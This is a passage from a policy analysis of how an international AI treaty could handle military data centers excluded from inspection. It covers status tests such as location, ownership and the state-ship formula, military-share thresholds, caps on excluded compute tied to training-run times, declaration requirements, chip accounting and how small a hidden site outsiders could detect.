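A location test would let the United States exclude all of these data centers. Inspectors would lose access to Carlyle's commercial computing at Fort Bliss, and to Air Force sites where every customer might be a private firm. No one would have to describe the work as military. Other states could copy the arrangement cheaply, because a firm that builds on military land keeps its chips and customers and only has to pay rent.

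Limiting the test to land inside a base's guarded perimeter would not help much. The Air Force intends to move the fence where feasible, so that data center staff can get to work without passing through base security. Those sites would then no longer qualify for the exclusion, but a state that wanted to keep them excluded could leave the fence where it was. *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (Escobar, 2026) describes the proposed Fort Bliss site as adjacent to the fence line, so moving a short stretch of fence could determine whether inspectors have access.

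A location on a military base is weak evidence that computing is military, because commercial operators also want protection from drones. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) cites a report that Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March. There can also be good military reasons to put computing on a base. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, argues that the military has to protect the servers it depends on.

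### Ownership, control and secrecy at the same sites

An ownership test would work better at Fort Bliss if it depended on who owned the building and the chips. Carlyle's data center would then remain open to inspection even though the Army owns the land. But the final contract could change this by giving the Army the buildings. The Texas Tribune reported in April that the tax treatment would depend partly on whether Carlyle or the Army ultimately owned the buildings. Under this test, ownership of the buildings could also determine whether inspectors may enter the 3-gigawatt complex.

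A strict ownership test would also exclude too little. Nguyen and Horowitz observed that US national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own. The agencies' work on rented chips would fail the test, however secret it was. A ministry could avoid this by buying the equipment, but it might then pay for capacity it needs only occasionally.

An assignment test could cover rented facilities, but the treaty would have to define control by what the ministry can do. For example, the ministry might need the sole right to decide which jobs run, admit users and replace the operator. Contracts would provide some evidence of this, and scheduling records would provide more if reviewers could see them. On the terms reported so far, the Army would control at most its own share of Fort Bliss. If formal assignment were enough, a state could create a military computing command and assign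 every large campus to it, much as the Soviet Union created its coastal defense force.

Under a classification test, the state would decide which sites were approved for secret work. Approval can be expensive, but firms with valuable models already pay for similar protection, and a secure building can also run commercial jobs. The test suits a single room or hall better than a whole campus. At Fort Bliss, it could exclude the military's secure portion and keep Carlyle's part under the treaty, as long as the Army did not extend the approval to the whole site.

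### The law of the sea's rule for state ships

Governments that ran merchant fleets raised a similar problem in maritime law. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that the *Pesaro*, a merchant ship that the Italian government owned and operated for ordinary trade, was immune from a claim over undelivered cargo. A private competitor would have had to answer the same claim. A convention signed in Brussels that year instead made state-owned trading ships subject to the same liability rules as private ones.

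The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines warships by status alone. A warship must belong to the armed forces, carry its country's distinguishing marks, have a commissioned officer in command and have a crew under military discipline. Under Article 236, other ships that a state owns or operates are exempt from the convention's rules on marine pollution only if they are also "used, for the time being, only on government non-commercial service".

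Under the same formula, a data center would qualify only while the state owned or operated it and used it solely for noncommercial purposes. Fort Bliss would not qualify while Carlyle sold capacity there, nor would Party A's campus while the firm trained its commercial model there. At either site, a separate hall that the defense ministry ran for its own work could qualify.

Under the words "for the time being", the exclusion would end as soon as the use changed. If Party A's ministry had the whole campus for 2.4 hours a day, with its own staff in charge, the exclusion could apply during those hours. Inspectors could visit during the other 21.6 hours, once the ministry had removed its data.

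The table compares the status tests. It assumes that the ministry's chips on Party A's campus are in a separate hall and that a private firm owns the data centers on the US bases.

| Condition for exclusion | Party A's campus | Fort Bliss as planned | Air Force site with no military user |
|---|---|---|---|
| On military land | Fails unless the ministry acquires the land | Whole site passes | Whole site passes |
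| State owns the building and chips | Fails unless the state buys them | Fails | Fails |
| Ministry decides which jobs run | Only the ministry's hall can pass | Only the military's portion can pass | Fails |
| Approved for secret work | Any part that Party A approves | The secure portion, and any other part the government approves | Fails unless the government approves it |
| State-ship formula | Only the ministry's hall can pass | Only the military's portion can pass | Fails |

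The state-ship formula is harder to enforce for computing than for shipping. Dockworkers, customs officers and competitors can see a freighter load its cargo in port, but outsiders cannot see a commercial job start on a chip. A training run also produces a model that remains valuable after the site's use changes. Party A could take over the campus for 90 days of supposedly non-commercial service, train a model and return both the campus and the model to the firm. To prevent this, the treaty could count a run as commercial if any firm had the right to sell the resulting model.

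Maritime law also gives other states few ways to check a claim that a ship is immune. On the high seas, a warship may board a private foreign ship on reasonable suspicion of piracy, but may not board a state ship used only on government non-commercial service. An AI treaty that copied this test would need its own way to check claims, such as a challenge inspection or a review of a site's customer accounts.

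The pollution exemption still requires states to ensure that their exempt ships follow the convention as far as is reasonable and practicable. That obligation is useful, but it would be too weak for AI training, because a state could argue that obeying a limit was impractical for its most important military project. The limits would have to apply in full at excluded sites.

### Who bears the cost of a change in status

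A firm that sold its campus to the defense ministry and leased most of it back would lose little. If Party A's firm sold its campus outright, however, it would lose 500,000 H100-equivalents and the ability to serve customers from them, and any replacement chips at an ordinary commercial site would be open to inspection. Few firms would accept this to hide one training run, so a strict ownership test would probably deter most of them.

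The cost is less of a deterrent to a state. If each H100-equivalent costs $30,000, the chips on Party A's campus are worth $15 billion. The Pentagon has requested almost twice as much for AI supercomputers and supporting infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop. A major power could afford to buy a campus of this size, and it would own useful equipment. If the state already owned the firm, the purchase would only move money between its own accounts.

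A state could also compensate the firm for its losses by overpaying for the campus, hiring the firm to run it and licensing the firm to sell the finished model. The treaty could make such schemes harder by refusing the exclusion if the former owner kept any right to the computing capacity or the models, or any right to buy back the site. The firm and the ministry might hide a side agreement, but they would have to keep it from lenders, auditors and employees, any of whom might reveal it.

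Building a new commercial center on military land avoids most of these costs. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the companies at Fort Bliss and Dugway are likely to invest billions of dollars in each project. The Army contributes underused land. Under a location test, private investors would pay for the excluded site and the firm would keep its business.

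Cost would be a bigger obstacle to excluding many sites. At the same price per chip, buying all of Party A's 10 million H100-equivalents would cost $300 billion. Staff might also leave if the army took over the whole industry. But a single campus would be enough for a serious violation, since Party A's campus could exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about half an hour.

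A state might also want the powerful model only for its own army. It could buy the campus, end all commercial work there and put officers in charge, which would satisfy even the state-ship formula without any relabeling. Limits on training would still apply, but routine inspectors would not be there to check compliance.

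## Thresholds for military share and total excluded computing power

A treaty could set numerical thresholds instead of judging a site's purpose or ownership. A military share test would let a state exclude a site only if military work makes up a minimum share of its computing, such as half. A cap would limit the total computing power a state may exclude, however military its sites are. Party A's campus has 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the defense ministry uses 10% of them, so it would fail a share test set at 50%. If the treaty instead capped exclusions at 5% of Party A's total of 10 million H100-equivalents, Party A could exclude the campus, which would use the entire allowance.

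A share test is meant to keep commercial work out of excluded sites. A cap on total excluded computing power limits the damage if commercial work gets in anyway, so it can be useful even when no one can tell military from commercial computing.

### Three ways to measure a military share

The most natural measure of military share is the military's chip-hours divided by all the chip-hours used at the site over some period. If the site has several kinds of chip, the calculation should weight each hour by the chip's capacity in H100-equivalents. Party A's campus, running at full capacity for a year, would provide 4.38 billion H100-equivalent hours, of which the ministry would use 438 million. This measure tracks the actual work fairly closely, although it counts an hour in which a chip is mostly idle between an analyst's questions the same as an hour of intensive training.

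A military share based on installed capacity is easier to check. It is the capacity assigned to the military divided by the capacity of the whole site, so inspectors can count chips instead of reading logs. But the ministry does not have to use the chips it holds. At a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could reserve 300,000 for a crisis and let the firm use 250,000 of those until then. The military share would be 60%, though the ministry would do only 10% of the computing.

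A spending test divides what the military pays for computing at the site by what all users pay. These payments appear in budgets and company accounts, which outsiders may be able to see. However, the firm and the ministry set the price themselves. If the ministry used 10% of the computing but paid ten times as much per chip-hour as everyone else, it would account for 53% of the spending. A firm also doesn't pay itself to train its own model, so unless the treaty assigned a price to that training, the ministry might be the only paying customer at the site, with a share of 100%.

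### How a state could raise the share

The result also depends on where the site begins and ends. If the ministry's 50,000 H100-equivalents are in a hall of their own, Party A could draw a boundary around that hall and as many commercial halls as the threshold allows. The largest total capacity it could exclude this way is the military capacity divided by the required share.

| Required military share | Largest area Party A could exclude (H100-equivalents) | Commercial capacity inside it |
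|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| 25% | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 90% | 55,556 | 5,556 |

A serious violation would be possible even under the strictest threshold in the table. At the speeds assumed earlier, 5,556 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 40 times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training.

A low threshold also gives a ministry a reason to scatter its work. Party A could spread 1 million H100-equivalents of military computing evenly across every data center in the country, meet a 10% threshold at each one, and exclude all 10 million H100-equivalents. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids states to split up clusters, or rotate chips among sites, to keep them below the size at which monitoring begins. A share test would need a similar rule against drawing or redrawing site boundaries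 to reach the threshold.

The averaging period matters as much as the boundary. Suppose the ministry takes its 10% by using the whole campus for 36.5 consecutive days a year. The campus is then 10% military measured over the year, 40% measured over the quarter in which the work falls, and 100% measured over those days alone. Party A would prefer a short averaging period if the exclusion, once granted, lasted for the rest of the year.

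Long averaging periods have the opposite weakness. Under a 90% threshold averaged over a year, an otherwise military campus could spend 36.5 days on commercial training. A campus the size of Party A's could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, roughly 500 times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. A treaty could fix both weaknesses by requiring sites to meet the threshold every week as well as over the year. This would burden ministries whose needs are irregular, since a week of low military use could end an exclusion that the site deserved.

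Running unnecessary military jobs also raises the military share. On a campus that is always busy, this is expensive because each added military chip-hour displaces a commercial one. But suppose that over a year the firm uses 40% of the available chip-hours, the ministry uses 10%, and the rest go unused. The military share of the hours used is then 20%. If the ministry filled the unused hours with simulations that nobody needed, the share would rise to 60% without delaying any commercial work. At 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and six cents per kilowatt-hour, the added electricity would cost about $200 million, which is little to spend on concealing the use of chips worth $15 billion.

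### Measuring the share means seeing the work

All these calculations assume that someone knows which jobs are military. Measuring the total is easier than identifying those jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could issue signed certificates for the size of a workload or the hours a chip has been active. It calls this compute accounting and separates it from workload classification, which aims to tell AI from other computing, or pretraining from deployment.

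Neither technique shows whom the work is for. A share test is therefore circular in the same way as a purpose test, because a site must allow inspection to prove that it qualifies for exclusion from inspection.

Inspectors could partly solve this problem by subtraction. The firm would open its commercial jobs to them, and they would treat the rest of its computing as military. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this method. Inspectors check the declared jobs, partly by rerunning them on secure machines, and then compare the computing those jobs used with the site's total, which they estimate with instruments such as power meters. Several parts of the method remain unsolved, including how to detect code and data designed to fool the rerun.

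*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that, under this method, a data center would have to keep a register of its chips' activities, let others verify it, and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Party A's campus could not meet the last requirement, because even if inspectors verified all of the firm's declared work, the ministry's 10% would leave enough computing for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

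The firm could also leave a commercial job off its list, and subtraction would count the job as military. So the method can't establish a military share, but it is still useful because it can show how much computing is hidden, which is the quantity a cap limits.

### Excluding the military hall only

If a treaty lets a state exclude only a physically separate part of a mixed site, no one has to calculate the site's military share. Party A could close the ministry's hall to inspectors, but the rest of the campus would stay open to routine inspection. The exclusion would cover 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of 500,000, and Party A could add commercial capacity to it only by moving chips or computing jobs into the hall.

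Arms control treaties have often relied on physical separation. Scher and colleagues point out that START I barred states from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, which made the missiles easier to monitor. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* required permanent storage sites to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment, and did not allow active units to be based inside.

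A data hall needs limits on its network connections as well as a fence, because a fast cable through the wall could let the ministry's chips join the firm's training run next door, or let the firm's jobs run in the closed hall. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips especially promising. A low-bandwidth connection can carry a finished model's input and output text, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check such a connection from outside the hall, and a meter on the power supply would show roughly how heavily the chips inside were being used.

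This boundary would weaken as developers learned to train models over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart expect that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, goes further. To test its proposals under hard conditions, it assumes that training can be spread over distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that comes true, limiting the size of each excluded hall would achieve little unless the treaty also limited their combined size.

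Separation would also require the ministry to move any jobs that are spread over the campus, and it could no longer borrow more chips when it is busy. A ministry that uses 50,000 H100-equivalents on average but sometimes needs 200,000 would have to choose between a hall that is too small in a crisis and one that is mostly idle the rest of the time. At the earlier price of $30,000 each, the additional 150,000 would cost $4.5 billion. Party A could reasonably ask for time to make the change, but the cost alone would not justify closing the commercial halls. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, among their best practices for verification.

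### Restricted-access sites under the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most detailed rules for closing part of an inspected area. Its inspections are challenge inspections, since they follow a suspicious event such as an underground tremor. The inspected state may declare restricted-access sites inside the area. The treaty text from CTBTO (2023), the organization preparing for the treaty's entry into force, limits each site to 4 square kilometers and all of them together to 50, so a state would need at least 13 sites to use the whole allowance.

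The sites must be at least 20 meters apart and have clearly defined boundaries that inspectors can reach. Inspectors may place equipment right up to a boundary and look at all the open ground inside. If they credibly show that they cannot do their job from outside, the state must let some of them in for specific tasks, while it covers anything unrelated. But the treaty gives the inspected state the final decision on access, so a stubborn government could probably keep them out.

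The allowance amounts to 5% of the largest permitted inspection area, 1,000 square kilometers. The treaty does not reduce the allowance for smaller inspections, so a state could close half of a 100-square-kilometer area. Even with the 20-meter gaps, a state could still place its sites side by side, with narrow corridors between them.

An AI treaty could copy the visible boundary, the right to place instruments beside it, and the limits on each site and on the total, but it should set those limits in computing power instead of land area. Land area is a very poor measure of how much training a site can do. The US Army has set aside 1,384 acres (about 5.6 square kilometers) at Fort Bliss for a data center complex that could hold around 2 million H100-equivalents, and two restricted-access sites would more than cover it.

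No one has applied these rules in a real inspection under the treaty. It has not entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

### How long a training run takes on excluded chips

To set a cap, negotiators need to know how quickly a given number of chips could carry out a forbidden training run. The time in seconds is:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization)

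Peak speed is the number of operations per second that one chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice, where it spends some of its time waiting for data and for other chips. With the 8-bit numbers assumed earlier, an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 50% utilization it performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

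Together, 10,000 chips perform 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100 times as long, about 117 days. The 500,000 chips on Party A's campus are 50 times as fast and would finish the larger run in about 2.3 days.

| Cap as a share of Party A's total | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
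| 0.001% | 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 5% | 500,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days |

Lower utilization would not rescue a generous cap. At 25%, Party A's campus would still reach 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

A 5% cap would let Party A exclude its entire campus from inspection, even though 95% of the country's computing would remain open to it. Scher and colleagues argue that states must track down existing chips as well as new ones, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

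Caps also need to count sites whose exclusion ended recently. If a cap applied only to the sites excluded on a given day, Party A could exclude one campus for a few days, reopen it and exclude another. Each firm in turn could carry out a forbidden run without the total exceeding the cap. To prevent this, the treaty could count a site against the cap for a year after its exclusion ended.

Allied states could try to combine their allowances. If ten allies each excluded 50,000 H100-equivalents and linked them, they would have as many hidden chips as Party A's campus has in total. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* dealt with alliances by setting limits for each group of states and separate limits for any single country. An AI treaty could do the same, or forbid links between excluded sites in different countries. It would also have to specify whose allowance a site counts against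 when one state owns the chips and another hosts them.

Unlike a share test, a cap on total excluded computing power can give the defense ministry a reason to oppose relabeling commercial chips as military. If Party A may exclude only 50,000 H100-equivalents and its ministry needs all of them, every excluded chip that secretly trains a commercial model is one the ministry cannot use for its own secret work. This works only if the cap is close to the real military need. Under a 5% cap, Party A could exclude 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the ministry could keep its 50,000 and still have 450,000 to offer firms.

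### Fixed and percentage caps as computing grows

A fixed cap limits excluded computing power to a set number of H100-equivalents. A percentage cap limits it to a share of each state's total, so the cap grows with the national stock of chips. Negotiators can choose figures that make the two caps equal for Party A on the day a treaty takes effect, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents and 0.5%, but the caps would soon diverge.

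Suppose Party A's computing doubles every year and, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. In the table, a multiple of 6 means the excluded chips can produce what would have taken six times as many chips at the start.

| Year | Party A's total (H100-equivalents) | Fixed cap of 50,000: effective power | Cap of 0.5%: H100-equivalents | Cap of 0.5%: effective power | Fixed cap needed to keep effective power constant |
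|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 20 million | 3 | 100,000 | 6 | 16,667 |
| 2 | 40 million | 9 | 200,000 | 36 | 5,556 |
| 3 | 80 million | 27 | 400,000 | 216 | 1,852 |

Both kinds of cap loosen over time, but the percentage cap loosens much faster. After three years it would cover most of a campus the size of Party A's, without any change in the treaty's text. Measuring in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, since a chip with twice the capacity uses twice as much of the allowance, but it does not account for better algorithms.

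The last column is uncertain. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts AI research partly to slow such gains, and a treaty that did slow them could lower its cap more gradually. Progress can also come in jumps, which a schedule based on the average rate would not account for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

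Someone would therefore need the power to lower the cap quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change certain thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China can each veto that approval, and either would have a strong reason to do so if it relied on its exclusions. Negotiators could avoid this by writing annual reductions into the treaty that take effect unless the parties agree to stop them.

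Another weakness of percentage caps is that a state can raise its allowance by inflating its total. Old chips in a warehouse would count toward the total unless the treaty left them out. A rule in the draft would make this easier, since it treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The rule is sensible for keeping chips from disappearing, but under a 0.5% cap, every 200 H100-equivalents of broken chips would let a state exclude one more working H100-equivalent.

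Fixed caps are uneven, and perhaps unfair, in a different way. A cap that leaves 99.5% of Party A's computing power open to inspection could let a small country with 50,000 H100-equivalents in total exclude all of them. A percentage limit would be stricter for the small country.

The European forces treaty combined percentage limits with fixed limits, and the strictness of each combination depended on whether the greater or the lesser limit applied. Each state could keep decommissioned equipment outside the main limits, up to 1% of its holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. When states took equipment out of permanent storage for repair without notice, the limit at each site was 10% of each category or ten items, whichever was less. In an AI treaty, a limit of "0.5% or 50,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is less" would cap Party A's exclusion at 50,000 however fast its total grew, and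 would let a country with 1 million H100-equivalents exclude only 5,000. If the rule said "greater" instead, the smaller country could exclude 50,000, and Party A's allowance would double every year along with its total.

### Internal security vehicles in Article XII

Article XII of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* exempts armored infantry fighting vehicles that belong to internal security organizations, but only up to 1,000 per state. Any above that number count toward the ordinary limits on the state's forces. Countries such as the Soviet Union had heavily armed police and interior ministry troops, and the negotiators did not want to count all their vehicles as part of the army. They also feared that a state would hide army equipment in these forces.

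The limit of 1,000 covers only infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers and have a cannon of at least 20 millimeters. Armored personnel carriers, which usually have lighter weapons, are exempt in internal security organizations without any numerical limit, as are the more heavily armed combat vehicles and certain attack helicopters. A state at the limit could therefore keep adding personnel carriers. In the Soviet dispute of 1990 and 1991, the settlement for the rocket forces concerned personnel carriers, which the limit did not cover. An AI treaty that capped only one type of chip would have the same gap, because a state could fill its excluded sites with another type.

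Two further rules support the limit. No more than 600 of the exempt vehicles may be in the treaty's flank zone, which runs from Norway and the Leningrad region to Turkey and the Caucasus. A state must also tell the others when it transfers treaty equipment from its regular forces to another organization, but may wait until the day the transfer takes effect. For AI, the equivalent of the flank rule would be a limit on each site. Same-day notice would be far too late, because Party A's campus can reach 10^24 FLOP in only 34 minutes.

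A state may exceed 1,000 if the excess counts against the limits on its army. For example, it may have 1,500 such vehicles in its interior ministry if it makes room for 500 of them under those limits. This is useful because it discourages additional exemptions without forbidding them, but it requires a general limit for the excess to count against. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the size of each training run but sets no fixed ceiling on a state's total computing. A treaty of that type would need a simpler rule, under which any computing above the cap on excluded computing becomes open to routine inspection.

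By chance, both precedents come to about 5%. The test ban treaty lets a state close up to 50 of 1,000 square kilometers to inspectors, and 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles are 5% of the 20,000 armored combat vehicles that any one country may have. Negotiators would be mistaken to adopt the same figure for computing because it is familiar. An army that hid 5% of its armored vehicles would gain a small advantage and would still have to fight a war to use it, whereas 5% of Party A's chips could finish a forbidden training run within an hour.

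States may find a softer rule from the European treaty easier to accept. That treaty exempts some equipment, such as items awaiting export or used only for research. If a state reports an unusually high number of these items in more than two annual exchanges in a row, the others can ask it to explain. An AI treaty could require a similar explanation when excluded computing rises sharply, even if it stays below the cap. If states had to wait two years, though, the explanation would come too late to be of much use.

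### When a safe cap is too small for the military

A government's best argument against a cap is that any cap low enough to prevent a forbidden run would be too low for its armed forces. The formula supports this argument for strict treaties. Solving it for the number of chips instead of the time gives the largest cap that would keep a state from reaching a given limit within a year of continuous training.

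| Limit on one training run | Largest cap that prevents it for a year (H100-equivalents) | Party A's ministry would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | About 1,600 times the cap |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | About 160 times the cap |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | About 16 times the cap |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | About 1.6 times the cap |

No ministry could run a modern intelligence service on 32 chips. It would need computing power for everyday use of AI models as well as for training them. Suppose 3 million military staff each have a model process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, much of it through automated agents. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to process it. If the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, this work would occupy about 35,000 H100-equivalents.

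Most of that work would not need an exclusion. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, for example, is unclassified, and inspectors could visit the chips behind it under managed access. But even if only a tenth of the work were too secret for such visits, the ministry would need 3,500 H100-equivalents for it, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days.

So under a treaty as strict as the draft by Scher and colleagues, no cap can both meet military needs and rule out a violation. That draft has no exclusions, which is consistent with this. A treaty with a limit of 10^27 FLOP could allow a cap near what Party A's ministry uses, but only until better algorithms made smaller runs just as dangerous. If negotiators want both a large exclusion and a strict training limit, the cap will slow a violation but not prevent it. Such a cap can still be worth having, because a run that takes 23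 days instead of two gives whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services more time to notice it.

Some of the conflict would disappear if excluded chips could run models but not train them. One arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe groups 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Thousands of such groups could run models for analysts without being able to train a large model together. How much this helps depends on the training limit. One group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about three months to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also have to check the wiring before the ministry moved in, and they would need a way to confirm that no one changed it afterward.

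Others doubt that military computing should get an allowance at all. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes infrastructure to monitor the computing that participating states use for military AI. The paper hypothesizes that additional computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military uses than in AI generally, though it leaves this for research to confirm. If so, even a capped exclusion would exempt the computing that most needs monitoring. A defense ministry would probably reply that it wants secrecy because of that same link between computing and military power.

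Wartime needs make a fixed limit harder to defend. Party A might accept a limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents in peacetime but insist on the right to exceed it in an emergency. The European forces treaty allowed something similar in its flank zone, where a group of states could temporarily deploy up to 459 additional tanks, with no more than 153 in any one country. Tanks take time to move and are visible when they arrive, but with a temporary increase to 500,000 H100-equivalents, Party A could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.3 days, before the other parties had agreed on whether there was an emergency.

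## Mandatory declaration of excluded sites

A cap on excluded computing power works only if the other parties know how much a state has excluded. Negotiators could therefore allow a state to keep inspectors out of a site only if it has declared the site's existence to the other parties.

A government can hide what a data center does, such as which intercepted messages an agency analyzes there, or it can hide the site itself. Most of the reasons for an exclusion concern secrecy about what a site does. The US exclusion under the Additional Protocol protects both kinds of secret, and the older US list of eligible facilities names only sites that inspectors may visit. An AI treaty could instead require a list of the sites that inspectors may not visit.

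Suppose a rival's satellite photographs a new building in Party A with a large substation and rows of cooling units. If Party A has no duty to declare its excluded sites, it can end the inquiry by saying the building is one of them. If it must declare them, the rival can check whether the building is on the list. If it isn't, Party A has violated the treaty, regardless of what the chips inside were used for.

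### Levels of declaration

| Item declared | What other parties can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of excluded sites | Notice a sudden increase | Very little |
| Location | Check whether a building they have found is on the list | Where to aim |
| Operator | Compare the claim with the operator's contracts and customers | Which staff to bribe or recruit |
| Number and type of chips | Subtract them from the national total | The size of military computing |
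| Power capacity | Check whether the chip count is plausible | Roughly the same as the chip count |
| Legal ground for the exclusion | Dispute the claim, or disprove it later | What kind of agency uses the site |

Declaring only the number of excluded sites is nearly useless. If Party A declares 12 sites and a rival finds a suspicious building, Party A can say the building is one of the 12. Declaring locations as well prevents this, and declaring chip counts makes it possible to check the total number of chips.

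The declaration should state the legal ground for an exclusion as specifically as secrecy allows, because a specific claim is easier to check. If Party A declares that the defense ministry alone decides which jobs run at a site, a customer's invoice could disprove it, whereas Party A could defend a claim of "national security" in almost any case.

A party also has to declare an excluded site before the chips there start operating, because a forbidden run on Party A's campus could finish within an hour. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moves AI chips. The same rule could apply to chips on their way to an excluded site.

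Large ministries lose track of equipment, so a treaty should let states correct honest mistakes. But if a state could add a site to the list after a rival had found it, it would have little reason to declare the site earlier. Corrections should therefore count only if they arrive before another party asks about the site. The treaty would also need a rule for states that refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation such a refusal can be treated as a sign of a more serious violation.

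### Accounting for every chip

Nuclear inspectors already check totals this way. Facilities give the IAEA itemized lists of their nuclear material, and the agency compares them with its own findings to detect losses (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec considers a similar confidential inventory of data center hardware sound in concept but hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

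To account for AI chips, the other parties start with every chip a state has made or imported, minus exports and chips that inspectors have seen destroyed. They then subtract the chips at inspected sites and those declared at excluded sites. The state has to explain any that remain. The figures below assume that Party A excludes only the ministry's hall.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made or imported, minus exports and destroyed chips | 10,000,000 |
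| Minus chips that inspectors count at open sites | 9,800,000 |
| Minus chips declared at excluded sites | 50,000 |
| Remainder to explain | 150,000 |

If Party A had to account for 150,000 chips, it might show inspectors 100,000 in warehouses and trace another 30,000 to clusters too small for the treaty to cover. That would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. Without the duty to declare excluded sites, 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, and Party A could attribute all of them to secret sites.

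The result depends on the accuracy of the first line, Party A's total. An error of 1% there would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of the ministry's hall. Real errors can be much larger. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. An account based on legal imports and domestic production would omit these chips, so the remainder could be zero while a hidden site held hundreds of thousands of them.

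Records in the exporting or transit country may still reveal a gap between the chips shipped and the chips accounted for. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish where the chips are, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

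Accounts of new chips should be better than those of existing ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect tracking from the factory to work because few firms can make the parts. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If Party A's computing power doubled every year, chips that predated the treaty would make up at most an eighth of its total after three years. But any chips already hidden would still work, and better algorithms would make them more useful.

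Party A could also falsify the third line of the table. It could declare 200,000 H100-equivalents at the ministry's hall, install only 50,000 there and put the other 150,000 in a secret building. The remainder would then be zero. A cap would discourage this, since every declared chip counts against it, but the other parties would also want evidence that the declared chips were at the hall.

Electricity use provides some evidence of how many chips a site has. Scher and Thiergart report that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 200,000 would need about 260 megawatts and the ministry's 50,000 only about 65. Party A could make up the difference with electric heaters. That would cost about $100 million a year at six cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the $4.5 billion value of the chips being hidden. Power supply is therefore better evidence that a site has too many chips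 than that it has too few.

The type of chip also matters, because a state that declared old chips and installed new ones could more than double a site's capacity without drawing more power. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

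### How small a site outsiders can find

The other parties need a way to find sites that are missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site outsiders could find if its owner did not try to hide it.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Chance of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Large cooling plant and power connection | High |
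| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers unusually large for the building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Equipment that fits in a 12-meter container | Very low |

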